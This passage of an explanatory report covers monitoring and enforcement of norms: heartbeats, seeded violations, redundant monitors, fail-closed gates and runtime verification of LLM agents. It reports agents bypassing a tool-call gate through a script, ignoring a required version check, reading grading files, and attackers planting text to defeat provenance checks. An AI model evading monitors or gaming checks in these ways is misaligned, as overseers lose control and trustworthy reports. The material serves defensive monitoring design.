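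Unknown cases will pile up unless somebody has a duty to resolve them. The company could oblige whoever runs the payment system to supply any missing message within a day. The monitor could check this norm itself, because a gap in the message numbers activates the duty and the arrival of the missing message fulfils it. This would not work if the feed stopped completely, because no gap would appear.

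The company also has to decide what happens when nobody can recover the record. If it always drops the case, an agent that can suppress its own records can avoid penalties, but if it always assumes a violation, it penalises honest agents for network faults. When a payment has not yet gone out, the company can avoid this choice by holding the money until the evidence arrives, though this causes a delay. When the payment has already gone out, the size of the possible loss is a sensible guide to how long to keep looking. A missing record that could conceal a payment of 40,000 euros justifies a longer search than one that could only conceal a late invoice for 50 euros.

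## Testing the monitor and adding others

Gaps in message numbering can reveal a lost message, but not a feed that has stopped altogether. To detect that kind of fault, the organisation needs regular output that a failed monitor could not produce. It can check that the monitor still responds, or plant violations and check that the monitor reports them. It can also run several monitors and compare their output, although this helps only if they fail at different times.

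### What a heartbeat covers

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at fixed intervals while it is running. If the purchasing monitor sends one every minute, five minutes without a heartbeat suggests that it has stopped.

The heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it still works. When the feed stops at noon, the program keeps running and every heartbeat arrives on time. To detect this failure, the company can have the payment system put a dummy record into the feed every minute and have the monitor send its heartbeat only after a dummy record arrives. The heartbeat then stops when the feed stops, but it would still continue if the program had loaded no rules.

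| Fault | Does a plain heartbeat reveal it? | Does a heartbeat tied to dummy records? | Does a seeded violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The feed stops | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program has loaded no rules | No | No | Yes |
| Alerts go to an unread inbox | No | No | Yes, if the recipient has to confirm |
| A filter drops payments above 20,000 euros | No | No | Only if the seed is above 20,000 euros |

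A heartbeat also needs a recipient that does not depend on the program being checked. After the watchdog in Wu's assistant had been down for seven days, Wu gave it a heartbeat file, and a separate job now checks the file's age. Warnings that the message gateway has failed now bypass the gateway.

### Telling a dead monitor from a slow one

A program that waits for a heartbeat needs a limit on how long to wait. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) examines what such a limit can guarantee in systems with no upper bound on message delay, clock drift or the time a program needs for one step. In these systems, nobody can tell a crashed program from a very slow one, because the missing heartbeat may still arrive.

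They therefore allow failure detectors to make mistakes. Each program keeps a list of the programs it suspects of having crashed, and can later take a name off the list. Two kinds of property describe how good these lists are:

- Completeness means that every program that crashes eventually comes under permanent suspicion.
- Accuracy limits false suspicions. In the strictest version, nobody suspects a program before it crashes. In the weakest, there is at least one working program that nobody suspects after some point in time.

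Neither property is worth much alone. A detector that always suspects everybody is complete, and one that never suspects anybody is accurate.

Most detectors use time-outs. If the watcher waits five minutes and a heartbeat takes seven, the watcher suspects the monitor after five minutes, drops the suspicion when the heartbeat arrives, and waits longer from then on. In many real systems the wait eventually becomes long enough that at least one program is no longer falsely suspected, but Chandra and Toueg show that no method can guarantee this if delays have no limit. With a longer wait, the watcher also takes longer to notice a real crash.

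Only one watcher needs to notice that the monitor has crashed. In Chandra and Toueg's procedure, the programs regularly send each other their lists of suspects, and each program adds the names it receives to its own list. It removes a name when it hears from that program directly. If one watcher keeps suspecting a crashed monitor, all the others come to suspect it too.

Their algorithms for reaching agreement tolerate false suspicions, so a bad detector can delay a decision but cannot cause a wrong one. An organisation can copy this by changing the monitor's verdicts to "unknown" when a heartbeat is late and taking no other action. If the monitor was only slow, its records will arrive and settle the open cases.

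All of this concerns programs that halt for good, which is how Chandra and Toueg define a crash. A monitor that keeps running on an empty feed has not crashed, so even a perfect failure detector would never suspect it.

### Planting violations

A seeded violation, one committed deliberately as a test, checks every step between an event and the response to it. Suppose the finance director has a test agent move 12,000 euros between two of the company's own accounts without approval. This breaks norm 1 but costs the company nothing. If a manager receives the alert and confirms it, every step from the payment record to the alert worked for that payment.

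A test that hands a made-up record straight to the rule program is worth less because it leaves out the payment system and the feed. A record marked "test" might get special treatment, so the director should keep the list of seeds separately and consult it only after the alert, to cancel the sanction. The manager should not know which alerts come from seeds, since people may handle a known test more promptly than a real violation.

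Wu tests every new check in a similar way, by introducing the fault it should catch and removing the fault once the check has reported it. Besides the 67 empty checks, these sabotage tests exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code, and tests whose sample data were based on the same mistaken assumption as the program.

In a larger exercise, Wu damaged the system in 16 ways, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after Wu added new checks in response to the six. Because Wu fixed the system to pass this test, the result gives little idea of how the checks would handle other kinds of damage.

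A sabotage test of this kind shows only whether a check works on the day it is installed, so a monitor in use also needs to be tested with planted violations at regular intervals.

Obligations take longer to test than prohibitions. To test norm 2, the agent makes a small payment and files no invoice, and the alert is due 24 hours later. This test covers the payment records, the rule program and the clock, but not the filing records, whose loss would cause a visible failure anyway.

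### How often to test

Suppose the monitor fails silently once every 200 days on average and is no more likely to fail when old than when new. Suppose also that every test finds any fault and engineers then repair it. If tests are ten days apart, a fault goes unnoticed for about five days on average. The blind fraction, which is the share of time the monitor is silently failed, is then about 5/200, or 2.5%. Safety engineers do the same calculation for equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, and call the regular check a proof test.

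For tests T days apart and a failure rate of λ per day, the exact formula is

blind fraction = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

This is close to λT/2 when T is short compared with the average time to failure. With λ = 1/200, it gives:

| Days between tests | Blind fraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 7.1% |
| 200 | 37% |

In the last row, the probability that the monitor has failed rises from zero to 63% over the 200 days and averages 37%. Repair time does not count as blind time, because the company knows the monitor is down and can check payments by hand.

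The test interval also limits how many payments the company has to recheck. If the monitor detected a seed on 10 March but failed the next test on 20 March, the fault began between those dates, and the company has to recheck only the payments from those ten days.

For obligations, the deadline adds to the delay in detecting a fault. With one seed a day for norm 2, a break in the payment records stays hidden for an average of 36 hours, 12 until the next seed and 24 until the missing alert is due. The blind fraction is then about 0.75%, three times the figure for norm 1. If a norm gives agents 30 days to close a supplier's account, the same fault stays hidden for about 30.5 days and the blind fraction is around 13%, even with daily seeds. The company could add a test norm with the same activating event and a deadline of one minute. This would expose a lost record quickly, but it would not test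 the wording of the real norm.

The assumption that tests find every fault matters more than the interval between tests. Suppose daily seeds find 80% of faults, and the rest, which occur once per 1,000 days on average, stay hidden until a yearly inspection. These faults might affect only certain suppliers or amounts that no seed has used. They would leave the monitor at least partly blind for about 16% of the time. Testing every hour would not reduce that figure, but varying the seeds' amounts, suppliers and times of day would.

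The 200-day figure is also hard to establish, because a company can count only the failures it has found. A long run without a known failure may mean that the monitor is reliable or that the tests are poor.

### What a missed test means

Even a working monitor misses some violations, so one missed seed does not prove that it has failed. Suppose a working monitor catches 90% of violations. Ten days after its last test, the monitor in the example has about a 5% chance of having failed. In 1,000 such situations, it would be blind in 50 and miss the seed every time. It would be working in the other 950 and miss the seed in 95 of them. Blindness causes 50 of these 145 misses, so the probability that the monitor is blind after one missed seed is about 34%.

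If the company plants a second seed and the monitor misses that too, the probability that the monitor is blind rises to 84%, because all 50 blind cases remain but only nine or ten of the 95 others do.

This calculation treats a working monitor's misses as independent. But if the monitor always overlooks transfers between the company's own accounts, it will miss a second seed of that kind too, so the second seed should differ from the first.

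Under daily testing, a single miss is weaker evidence because the monitor has had only a day to fail. The probability that the monitor is blind starts at 0.5% and rises to about 5% after one missed seed, 33% after two and 83% after three. A working monitor would miss about three daily seeds a month, so the company needs a rule for misses, such as immediately planting two more seeds. A detected seed is more conclusive, because a blind monitor cannot report one. If the company pays someone to run the monitor, it can also reward them for catching secret seeds.

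Ordinary payments provide evidence of the same kind. If 2% of payments normally break a norm, a working monitor would raise an alarm for 1.8% of all payments. The probability that it raises none in 200 payments is 0.982²⁰⁰, or about 2.6%. A blind monitor never raises an alarm. If the probability of blindness was 5% beforehand, 200 payments without an alarm raise it to 67%.

However, the monitor would also report nothing if the agents were behaving better. If there is a 20% chance that they have stopped breaking the norm altogether, the probability that the monitor has failed drops from 67% to 19%. If they have certainly stopped, it stays at 5%, because a working monitor would also have reported nothing. Seeds avoid this problem because the company knows that a violation took place.

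### Two monitors and what they share

A second monitor can catch violations that the first misses if it fails between tests. If two monitors fail independently, each once per 200 days, and the company tests both on the same day every ten days, each is down about 2.5% of the time and both are down at once about 0.08% of the time. This is slightly more than 2.5% of 2.5% because both monitors are most likely to be down just before a test. Staggering the tests, so that the company tests the monitors alternately, one every five days, lowers the figure to about 0.05%.

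Monitors rarely fail quite independently. Let β be the share of each monitor's failures that hit both at once. Then

both blind ≈ β·λT/2 + ((1 − β)·λT)²/3

If β is a tenth, the shared failures contribute 0.25% and the coincidences 0.07%, for a total of 0.32%, four times the figure for independent monitors. A single monitor tested every day would do slightly better, at 0.25%. A third monitor with the same weaknesses would remove nearly all of the 0.07% but none of the 0.25%.

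The most obvious shared weakness is the feed, since two monitors that read the same one both receive nothing when it stops. They may also share a clock, staff register, rule file, server or alert inbox. A shared tool can make several checks fail together. In Wu's system, an automated tool added a line to eight job scripts but left out another line that the first one needed. The new validation step therefore failed in all eight scripts. Each time, a safeguard that lets jobs continue after an error skipped the step, and every test still passed.

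Monitors built on the same language model share a less visible weakness. If the model fails to recognise some disguised form of payment, three copies of it will all report "no violations", and the three reports are little better evidence than one. Wu had a language model review the assistant's output each day, and it found real faults, including two in itself. It also wrongly reported that a complete text had been cut short, because of a flaw in how it sampled the output. Wu concludes that such a judge can fail in the same ways as the system it judges and needs the same sabotage tests.

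Companies cannot easily measure β. At the rates above, a failure that affects both monitors happens on average once per 2,000 days, so a company has about a 70% chance of seeing none in two years. It is more practical to list everything the monitors share and separate what can be separated. For example, one monitor could read the payment system's feed and the other the bank's statements.

### Voting and false alarms

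A company with three monitors needs a rule for combining their alarms. Suppose a working monitor flags 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant payments, and the monitors' errors are independent.

| Monitors needed for an alarm | Violations caught, all working | Violations caught, one blind | Violations caught, two blind | Compliant payments flagged, all working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
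| Any one | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 3% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 81% | 0% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.0001% |

Accepting an alarm from any one monitor gives the best protection against silent failure, but it produces about 29 false alarms among 1,000 payments with 20 violations. Requiring two monitors to agree removes almost all of these false alarms, but if two of the three monitors are blind, the working monitor's alarms are never accepted.

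The company could penalise an agent only when two monitors agree, and investigate any payment that only one of them flags. These investigations also test the monitors. If one monitor flags ten payments in a month, investigators confirm that eight were violations, and a second monitor flagged none, the second monitor has almost certainly failed.

Voting does not help much if one party controls which votes count. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Chainlink, a network whose nodes report prices to blockchains. A rotating leader collects signed reports from more than half of the nodes and decides which ones to include. The network publishes the median once enough nodes have endorsed the collection. According to a security analysis cited in the paper, a dishonest leader could shift the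 reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace.

### Monitors that share observations

Monitors can also pool their observations before anyone judges whether a norm was violated. Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, in *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, use the example of a motorway with a priority lane. A car in that lane must leave it or have a permit before traffic becomes dense. One monitor observes whether the car is in the lane, another how dense the traffic is, and a third whether the car has a permit, so none can detect a violation alone. Each passes its observations to its neighbours, which takes one time step per link. With the traffic monitor in the middle, the network detects the violation in the example one step after it happens. In general, if such a network detects a violation at all, it does so within as many steps as it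 has monitors.

Pooling reports lets the network check norms that no single monitor could, but every fact in this example has only one observer, so there are more ways to fail. Testerink and colleagues' algorithm treats a fact as false if no report of it arrives on time, as the NPL engine does. A broken permit monitor therefore leads to false accusations, while a broken lane or traffic monitor fails silently. If each monitor fails once every 200 days and is tested every ten days, at least one of the lane and traffic monitors is blind about 5% of the time, twice the figure for a single monitor.

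The lane monitor could instead send an explicit "no car in the lane" at every step, so that the other monitors could treat a missing message as "unknown". This works best if all the monitors' clocks are synchronised. Testerink and colleagues assume they are, but acknowledge that this may not always be achievable.

Monitors that should have received the same records can also restore lost ones by sharing what they have. In *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) imagine robots on Mars that expect a message from ground control every 30 minutes, so a robot can tell when one is missing. It can then estimate what the message was from how often each kind is sent. While the robot is acting autonomously, 90% of messages are pings and 3% are orders to stop. It can also ask its neighbours. If ground control always sends the order "obey"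 to every robot at once, and the neighbours all received something else, the missing message was not "obey". If the neighbours missed the message too, the robots can still rule out some possibilities by comparing which messages each might have been sent.

Ancona and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that deals with both lossy records and distributed monitors. Their robots are an illustration, not an experiment. In the purchasing department, the equivalent would be a second monitor that still has a copy of message 43. If the payment system never sent the message, neither monitor would have it.

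### Monitors that crash while judging

Cooperation becomes harder when monitors can crash and no monitor can tell whether another has crashed or is slow. Suppose monitor A records payments and monitor B records approvals. A records a payment of 15,000 euros and has received nothing from B. It cannot wait indefinitely, so it has to output an opinion. If it outputs "violated" and B has the approval, the company gets a false alarm. Outputting "not violated" avoids that, but a real violation may go unreported if B has crashed.

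Many designs raise the alarm as soon as any monitor answers "false". Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) prove in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring in Distributed Systems* that, for some properties, no such design gives correct results and the monitors need more than two possible opinions. Extra opinions can express how sure a monitor is, so that a later, better-informed answer can overrule an early one.

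The number of opinions needed depends on how often new facts can reverse the verdict. For example, a large payment alone looks like a violation, an approval makes it compliant, and a record that the manager had withdrawn the approval makes it a violation again. Fraigniaud and colleagues call the length of the longest such sequence the alternation number, k. They prove that for every k up to the number of monitors, some property needs at least k opinions, and that k + 1 opinions are always enough.

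*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends the result to rules about sequences of events and shows how to build the monitors. It also shows that four verdicts (satisfied, violated, and a "presumably" version of each) can be too few even with only two monitors. The example is a rule that requires an acknowledgement for each of two kinds of request.

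More opinions help the monitors combine their observations, but they cannot recover facts that only a crashed monitor had observed. Bonakdarpour and colleagues point out this problem, and they guarantee a correct combined verdict on a given state only if no monitor crashes while the system is in that state. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) add that if delays have no limit, monitors cannot in general detect the real-time order of events. This matters for norm 1 if an approval has to come before the payment and the two records come from different systems. If a single system numbered both records, the order would be clear.

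To keep facts from disappearing with a monitor, several monitors have to observe each event. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate how many are necessary if up to t monitors fail and each working monitor is to obtain the complete record:

- If failed monitors only crash, at least t + 1 monitors must observe each event.
- If failed monitors can also lie or leave things out, at least 2t + 1 must observe it.

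If at most t monitors can fail, and they can crash but not lie, every monitor sends its observations to all the others, waits until at most t reports are missing, and merges what it has. Each event has t + 1 observers, so at least one of their reports is included. If only t monitors had observed the event, all of them could have crashed before sending anything, and the event would go unrecorded. If monitors can lie, a monitor accepts an event it has not observed itself only if t + 1 others report it, because at least one of them must be honest. For the same reason, anyone who relies on the monitors' verdicts about a norm that needs the complete record should ask for t + 1 matching verdicts.

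A silently failed monitor belongs in the second case even though it never reports a payment that didn't happen. Suppose at most one of three monitors fails, and two of them should have recorded a payment. One of these has failed silently and reports no payments, and the other is slow. The third monitor cannot wait for the slow one, which might have crashed, so it concludes that nobody paid. This example is not in the paper, but it shows that t + 1 observers are too few when a failed monitor looks like a working one. If the company knew an upper limit on delays, the third monitor could wait for both reports, and two observers would be enough as long as no monitor reported false payments.

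These numbers hold only if t is right. If three monitors read the same feed and it stops, all three fail together.

### Where the chain of checkers ends

Each of these checks can also fail. If the program that plants the seeds stops, there are no missed seeds to report, and the monitor appears to be passing its tests. The company could monitor the seeding program, but the new monitor would need checking too.

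In the mathematical results, this chain ends with an assumption. Chandra and Toueg assume that at least one program keeps working, and Rodríguez and colleagues assume that no more than t monitors fail. Adding another checker weakens the assumption but does not remove it, since more things have to go wrong together for a failure to stay hidden.

A company can make the chain much shorter by ending it with an alert that somebody expects. If a manager expects at least one seeded alert by five o'clock every working day, its absence can reveal a fault in the seeding program, the payment system, the feed, the rule program or the alert channel. But the manager might not notice, just as FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice that they had received no alarms for more than 90 minutes. A timer on a separate system could ring at half past five unless the manager has entered a code from that day's alert.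 A missing alert would then go unnoticed only if the timer failed and the manager forgot on the same day.

Additional checkers can also cause problems. Wu's program compared the register of jobs with the actual schedule and could correct the differences it found. A bug in the program added the same duplicate entry to the schedule three times. Wu now lets audits observe the system but not change it, and tries to retire an existing mechanism before adding a new one.

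Wu's own chain ends with a person who spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, without writing any code. They check how noisy the alerts are, how late messages arrive, how much the messages contain and how good the answers are. These sessions continued to find more than the automated checks did.

In the purchasing department, somebody could pick ten payments a week from the bank statement and look for each one in the monitor's log. This check is better at detecting a broken feed than at catching offenders. If the feed stops, all later payments that week are missing from the log, and if a filter drops one payment in 20, the sample includes a missing one in about 40% of weeks. If 2% of payments break a norm, the sample includes a violation in only about 18% of weeks.

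## Blocking actions and requiring proof of compliance

Seeded violations and weekly samples detect a broken monitor only after it has stopped checking some payments. The company can avoid this delay by using the monitor as a gate, so that no payment goes out without its approval. If the monitor crashes, all payments stop, so no violation can get through, and complaints from unpaid suppliers soon alert the company to the problem.

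Such a gate is fail-closed, meaning that payments stop when it doesn't respond, whereas a fail-open gate lets them go ahead. Suppose again that the feed stops at noon and at three an agent tries to release 40,000 euros without approval. The payment software sends the request directly to the gate, so the gate receives it even though the feed is down. The gate finds no approval on record and blocks the payment. It also blocks payments that managers approved after noon, so somebody will probably investigate the feed that afternoon.

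### Three conditions

Every route to a payment has to pass through the gate. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hidden in its code, and the rule covers only those its author has identified. In the purchasing department, the routes might include the payment software, the bank's website, a company credit card and a standing order.

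Agents that can run scripts have even more ways to bypass checks. The gate in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call (an agent's request to run a program or use a service) before it takes effect. In one test, the rule required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent called a script that did both without the check. The gate recorded only the call to the script, so it missed the violation. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead records operating-system activity, including every file a script opens and every host it contacts. It raises alerts and does not block anything, but a gate at that level could cover scripts too.

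The payment software also has to treat a missing answer as a refusal, because a crashed gate can't enforce anything. Schneider makes a related assumption, that the enforcement mechanism has enough control over a program to stop it.

Finally, the gate needs correct and complete facts, and agents must not be able to alter its rules or its memory. Schneider describes saving computing time by forwarding only events that could change the gate's state, and warns that a program could defeat the gate by corrupting the filter that selects them. A faulty filter could hide large payments from the gate just as it could from the monitor.

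### Gates that approve while blind

A fail-closed setting protects only against faults that leave the gate without an answer. If the gate can no longer detect violations but keeps returning "yes", it approves them and lets them through.

| Fault | Fail-closed gate | Fail-open gate |
|---|---|---|
| The gate crashes or times out | Blocks every payment | Lets every payment through |
| Approval records stop arriving | Blocks approved payments | Blocks approved payments |
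| No rules load, and the default is "deny" | Blocks every payment | Blocks every payment |
| No rules load, and the default is "allow" | Lets every payment through | Lets every payment through |
| The gate reuses an old "yes" | Lets violations through | Lets violations through |
| Some payments bypass the gate | Lets violations through | Lets violations through |

The choice between fail-closed and fail-open affects only the first row. The default for an empty rule file is a separate setting that is easy to overlook. VIGIL's published algorithm marks a run as safe if it finds no broken rule, so it would approve every run if it had no rules. The 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant would also have approved everything.

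Ordinary work tests only whether a gate can approve payments. A gate that approves dozens of legitimate payments a day might fail to block one that it should refuse, so the company still needs seeded violations to test whether the gate refuses them.

### Which norms a gate can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Three limits follow from this set-up:

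- The mechanism has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have produced.
- It cannot let a forbidden sequence of steps continue in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might stop at that point.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Policies that fit these limits are called safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens, and any run that breaks them has a finite beginning that no later step can repair. Norm 1 is a safety property because nothing later can undo the fact that an agent released 40,000 euros without approval. A duty to file an invoice "eventually" is not, because a run with no invoice so far could still include one later.

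Schneider's result also explains why a crashed fail-closed gate cannot cause a breach of norm 1. Ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies every prohibition. As Schneider points out, such a gate also blocks conduct that the policy allows.

Norm 2 is also a safety property, because it has a deadline and a finite record can prove a breach, but a gate can't enforce it. Schneider shows this with a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so it can't prevent a violation. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds.

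Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into a general test by separating actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Roughly speaking, a monitor can enforce a policy if every violation is completed by an action that it can block. Basin and colleagues give two examples:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can refuse every login until enough time has passed, so it can enforce this policy.
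- A delivery must follow each request within three time units. After three ticks without a delivery, nobody has broken the rule yet, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The fourth tick completes the violation, and the monitor can't block it.

The purchasing norms divide in the same way. The gate can block a payment that would breach norm 1, but when the 24 hours for norm 2 run out, there is no action to block. Halting the agent at hour 23 would make things worse, because it could no longer file an invoice.

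A more powerful monitor could act in the agent's place. Basin and colleagues mention models in which a monitor can insert actions as well as suppress them. A monitor with a copy of the invoice could file it just before the deadline. But it couldn't take over a duty that only the agent can carry out, such as reporting on a delivery that the agent inspected.

Basin and colleagues also require that a monitor never stop a compliant run. A gate that can no longer detect violations and approves every action meets this requirement, even though it prevents no violations. A fail-closed gate that has crashed does not meet it, because it blocks compliant actions as well as violations.

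### Turning an obligation into a precondition

The company can enforce much of norm 2 by making it a condition of something the agent wants to do. Under the new rule, an agent cannot release another payment until it has filed the invoice for its last one. An agent that hasn't filed would now breach the rule only by releasing the next payment, which the gate can refuse.

This version also removes two of the silent failures that affected norm 2 in the rule engine. It doesn't need a clock, so a stopped clock does no harm. It doesn't need the feed to report payments, because the gate approved them and can keep its own list. The gate still needs filing records, but if these go missing, it blocks agents who have filed, and they will complain.

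The rule may be too strict when suppliers send their invoices late. The company could instead allow each agent up to five missing invoices, which limits the number of actions rather than the time, as in Schneider's version that counts steps. If the company already has the invoice when it pays, it can be stricter and require the agent to file the invoice before the payment.

| Rule | What completes a breach | Can a gate stop it? | What remains unenforced |
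|---|---|---|---|
| File within 24 hours of paying | The deadline passes | No | The whole duty |
| No new payment while an invoice is missing | The next payment | Yes | The last invoice, and punctuality |
| No new payment while five invoices are missing | The next payment | Yes | Up to five invoices, and punctuality |
| No payment until its own invoice is on file | The payment itself | Yes | Cases where the invoice comes after the payment |

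The second and third rules cannot make an agent comply if it doesn't want to make another payment. A purchasing agent that has made its last payment before leaving the role has no reason to file the invoice. An agent that pays once a month can file a month late without having a payment refused. In Schneider's almost identical example, once a customer has paid for a service, the provider is forbidden to do anything except deliver it. The provider can comply by stopping altogether, in which case the customer gets nothing.

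The company can narrow this gap by requiring the invoice for other things too, such as the agent's next assignment or its release from the role. It also has to count missing invoices in a way agents can't reset. If the gate keeps a separate list for each agent, an agent with a missing invoice could ask a colleague to make its next payment, or return under a new name with an empty list.

VIGIL divides its work the same way: it checks prohibitions and preconditions before each tool call, and evaluates any obligations still open when the run ends. In one case, instructions for the Databricks data platform required agents to stop if the platform's command-line program was missing or out of date. An agent ran a version check, did not get the required result and carried on. Written as a precondition, the rule requires a successful version check before any Databricks command, so a gate can refuse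 the first command without one.

### Duties attached to permissions

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) attaches to permissions those duties that can only be fulfilled after the action that creates them. Its prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each tool call or message from an agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A rule engine outside the language model then permits or refuses it. AgenticRei also refuses the call or message if the engine crashes, times out or finds no matching rule.

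In one example, an agent is allowed to install software on a company computer but must notify the head of information security by a deadline. The system registers this duty before it returns the installation result to the agent, so the agent can't avoid incurring it. A separate component tracks the deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine.

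This creates duties more reliably than a design where the monitor has to learn about the payment from a feed. Joshi and colleagues rely on deadline tracking and later audits to check whether the agent performs the duty, so norm 2 would still depend on a working clock and somebody to receive the alert. Refusing by default doesn't protect duties either. If the link between a permission and its duty disappeared from the rule file, the engine would presumably still permit the action and register nothing.

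The system can also waive a duty. In an example from US banking, an agent must report certain payments to the authorities within 15 days unless the customer is exempt. If the list of exempt customers was out of date, the system could silently waive duties that still applied.

### Requiring the agent to prove compliance

The company can also require agents to prove that they complied. An agent that can't produce a receipt for an invoice by the deadline is then treated as not having filed the invoice. The rule doesn't make anyone file, but lost evidence shows up as an apparent violation, as lost filing records do in the rule engine. The company still needs a reliable list of payments to know which receipts to ask for.

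Requiring proof of compliance can heavily burden honest agents when evidence is scarce. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from public security tests through a monitor. Their general rules required prior approval for risky actions such as deleting data, paying money or sending files externally. On one set of records, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

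The records contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues therefore blame the records, not the logic of the rules. They measured how often a gate would have intervened, not how many tasks would have failed as a result. A company that wants to require approvals should first check that its systems record them.

Agents and attackers can also forge evidence. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where information in a run, such as a payee's details, came from. By planting one line of text in the record, an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. When the check accepted only information tied to the lookup that had produced it, this attack no longer worked, though others might. The rules still flagged as many attacks and as few harmless runs as before.

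In one recorded attack, the monitor accepted a tool call made before a deletion as an approval because it was named "confirm_for_deletion". Some evidence is weak even without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues note that an agent's own log is evidence only as far as the agent is cooperative. A good result is also weak evidence of compliance. Among tasks where every run passed its tests, they found that the agent had read the grading files in 7% of cases and had not used the developers' guidance in 17%.

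A receipt for norm 2 should therefore come from the invoice register and carry a digital signature that the agent can't produce. It should also identify the payment, the amount and the time of filing, so that an agent can't present the same receipt for two payments. Joshi and colleagues plan to add signed receipts of this kind, issued by whoever receives the notification or report. Their current prototype only simulates credential checks.

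A signed receipt proves only that the register accepted a document, which may not be a genuine invoice. If the register starts signing blank pages, agents have no reason to complain, so the register fails silently instead of the monitor. The company could reduce this risk by having the register compare each invoice with the supplier's records, and by occasionally submitting a blank page to check that the register rejects it.

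### When an agent cannot produce the evidence

An honest agent may be unable to file proof of compliance because the register is down. The organisation then needs a way for the agent to explain why it hasn't filed, and someone with a duty to respond. Baldoni, Baroglio, Micalizio and colleagues have extended MOISE organisations with accountability and exceptions, so that a specification can state who must report a problem with a goal and who must deal with the report.

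In the purchasing department, an agent could report at ten past two that the register had rejected its invoice. The specification would then oblige the register's operator to investigate. This gives agents a regular way to reveal faults in the equipment used to judge them, without waiting to be accused.

Agents can also invent excuses. If an agent reports that it could not file an invoice at ten past two, but twenty colleagues filed theirs at about that time, the report is probably false. An accepted excuse should extend the deadline or pass the case to a person, but it should not count as filing the invoice. Otherwise agents could abuse excuses as easily as the command a MOISE agent uses to declare its own goal achieved.

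The procedure depends on the agent to report problems. An agent that never learned of its duty won't report a problem with it, and an agent that broke norm 1 on purpose has good reason to stay silent.

### How well gates work in tests

Gates can improve results as well as compliance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested them on simulated airline customer service. Some booking tools in the simulation carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the observed failures left the bookings in a wrong state with no error message.

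In one study, four gates read the booking database before each change and refused changes that broke a specific rule. The gates raised the share of tasks that the small model GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. For the more capable GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the gate checked the database rather than the customer's claims.

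The gates varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, only two of them correctly. Even a correct refusal did not always help. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

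VIGIL covers rules that depend on several steps. On 152 recorded runs, it caught 69 of 72 violating runs and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 compliant ones. Two earlier gates that mainly judge one call at a time caught 34 and 40 of the violating runs, and a language model that read the whole record caught 48. The check took 0.27 seconds on average. The full process took 4.38 seconds, mostly because a language model first had to translate the written rules into formal ones. A company could store and reuse that translation.

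The translation can introduce errors. In one run, it turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about any change, so VIGIL flagged a harmless edit. If a translation made a prohibition too narrow, VIGIL would silently miss some violations.

The low proportion of VIGIL's alarms that are false also depends on how many runs contain violations. Nearly half of the test runs did, so about nine in ten alarms were correct. If only 20 payments in 1,000 broke a norm, a gate with the same error rates would block about 19 of them and 98 compliant payments. About five in six refusals would be mistakes, and the purchasing department would soon want to switch the gate off.

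### Choosing between fail-closed and fail-open

Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open. If a gate's code crashes, the software logs the error and carries out the request, so a faulty gate doesn't block legitimate work. In a purchasing department, the same choice would turn a crash into a silent failure unless somebody read the error log. Joshi and colleagues' system instead blocks every action that its engine fails to evaluate.

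A third option is to decide by risk. In Malomgré and Simoens (2026), *The Alignment Flywheel*, one component proposes actions and another, called the Safety Oracle, rates their safety and its own uncertainty. The system also tracks how thoroughly people or programs have checked the Oracle on similar cases. An enforcement layer then decides what to do:

- For high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations, it blocks the action if the Oracle times out, if its uncertainty is high, or if similar cases have had too little checking.
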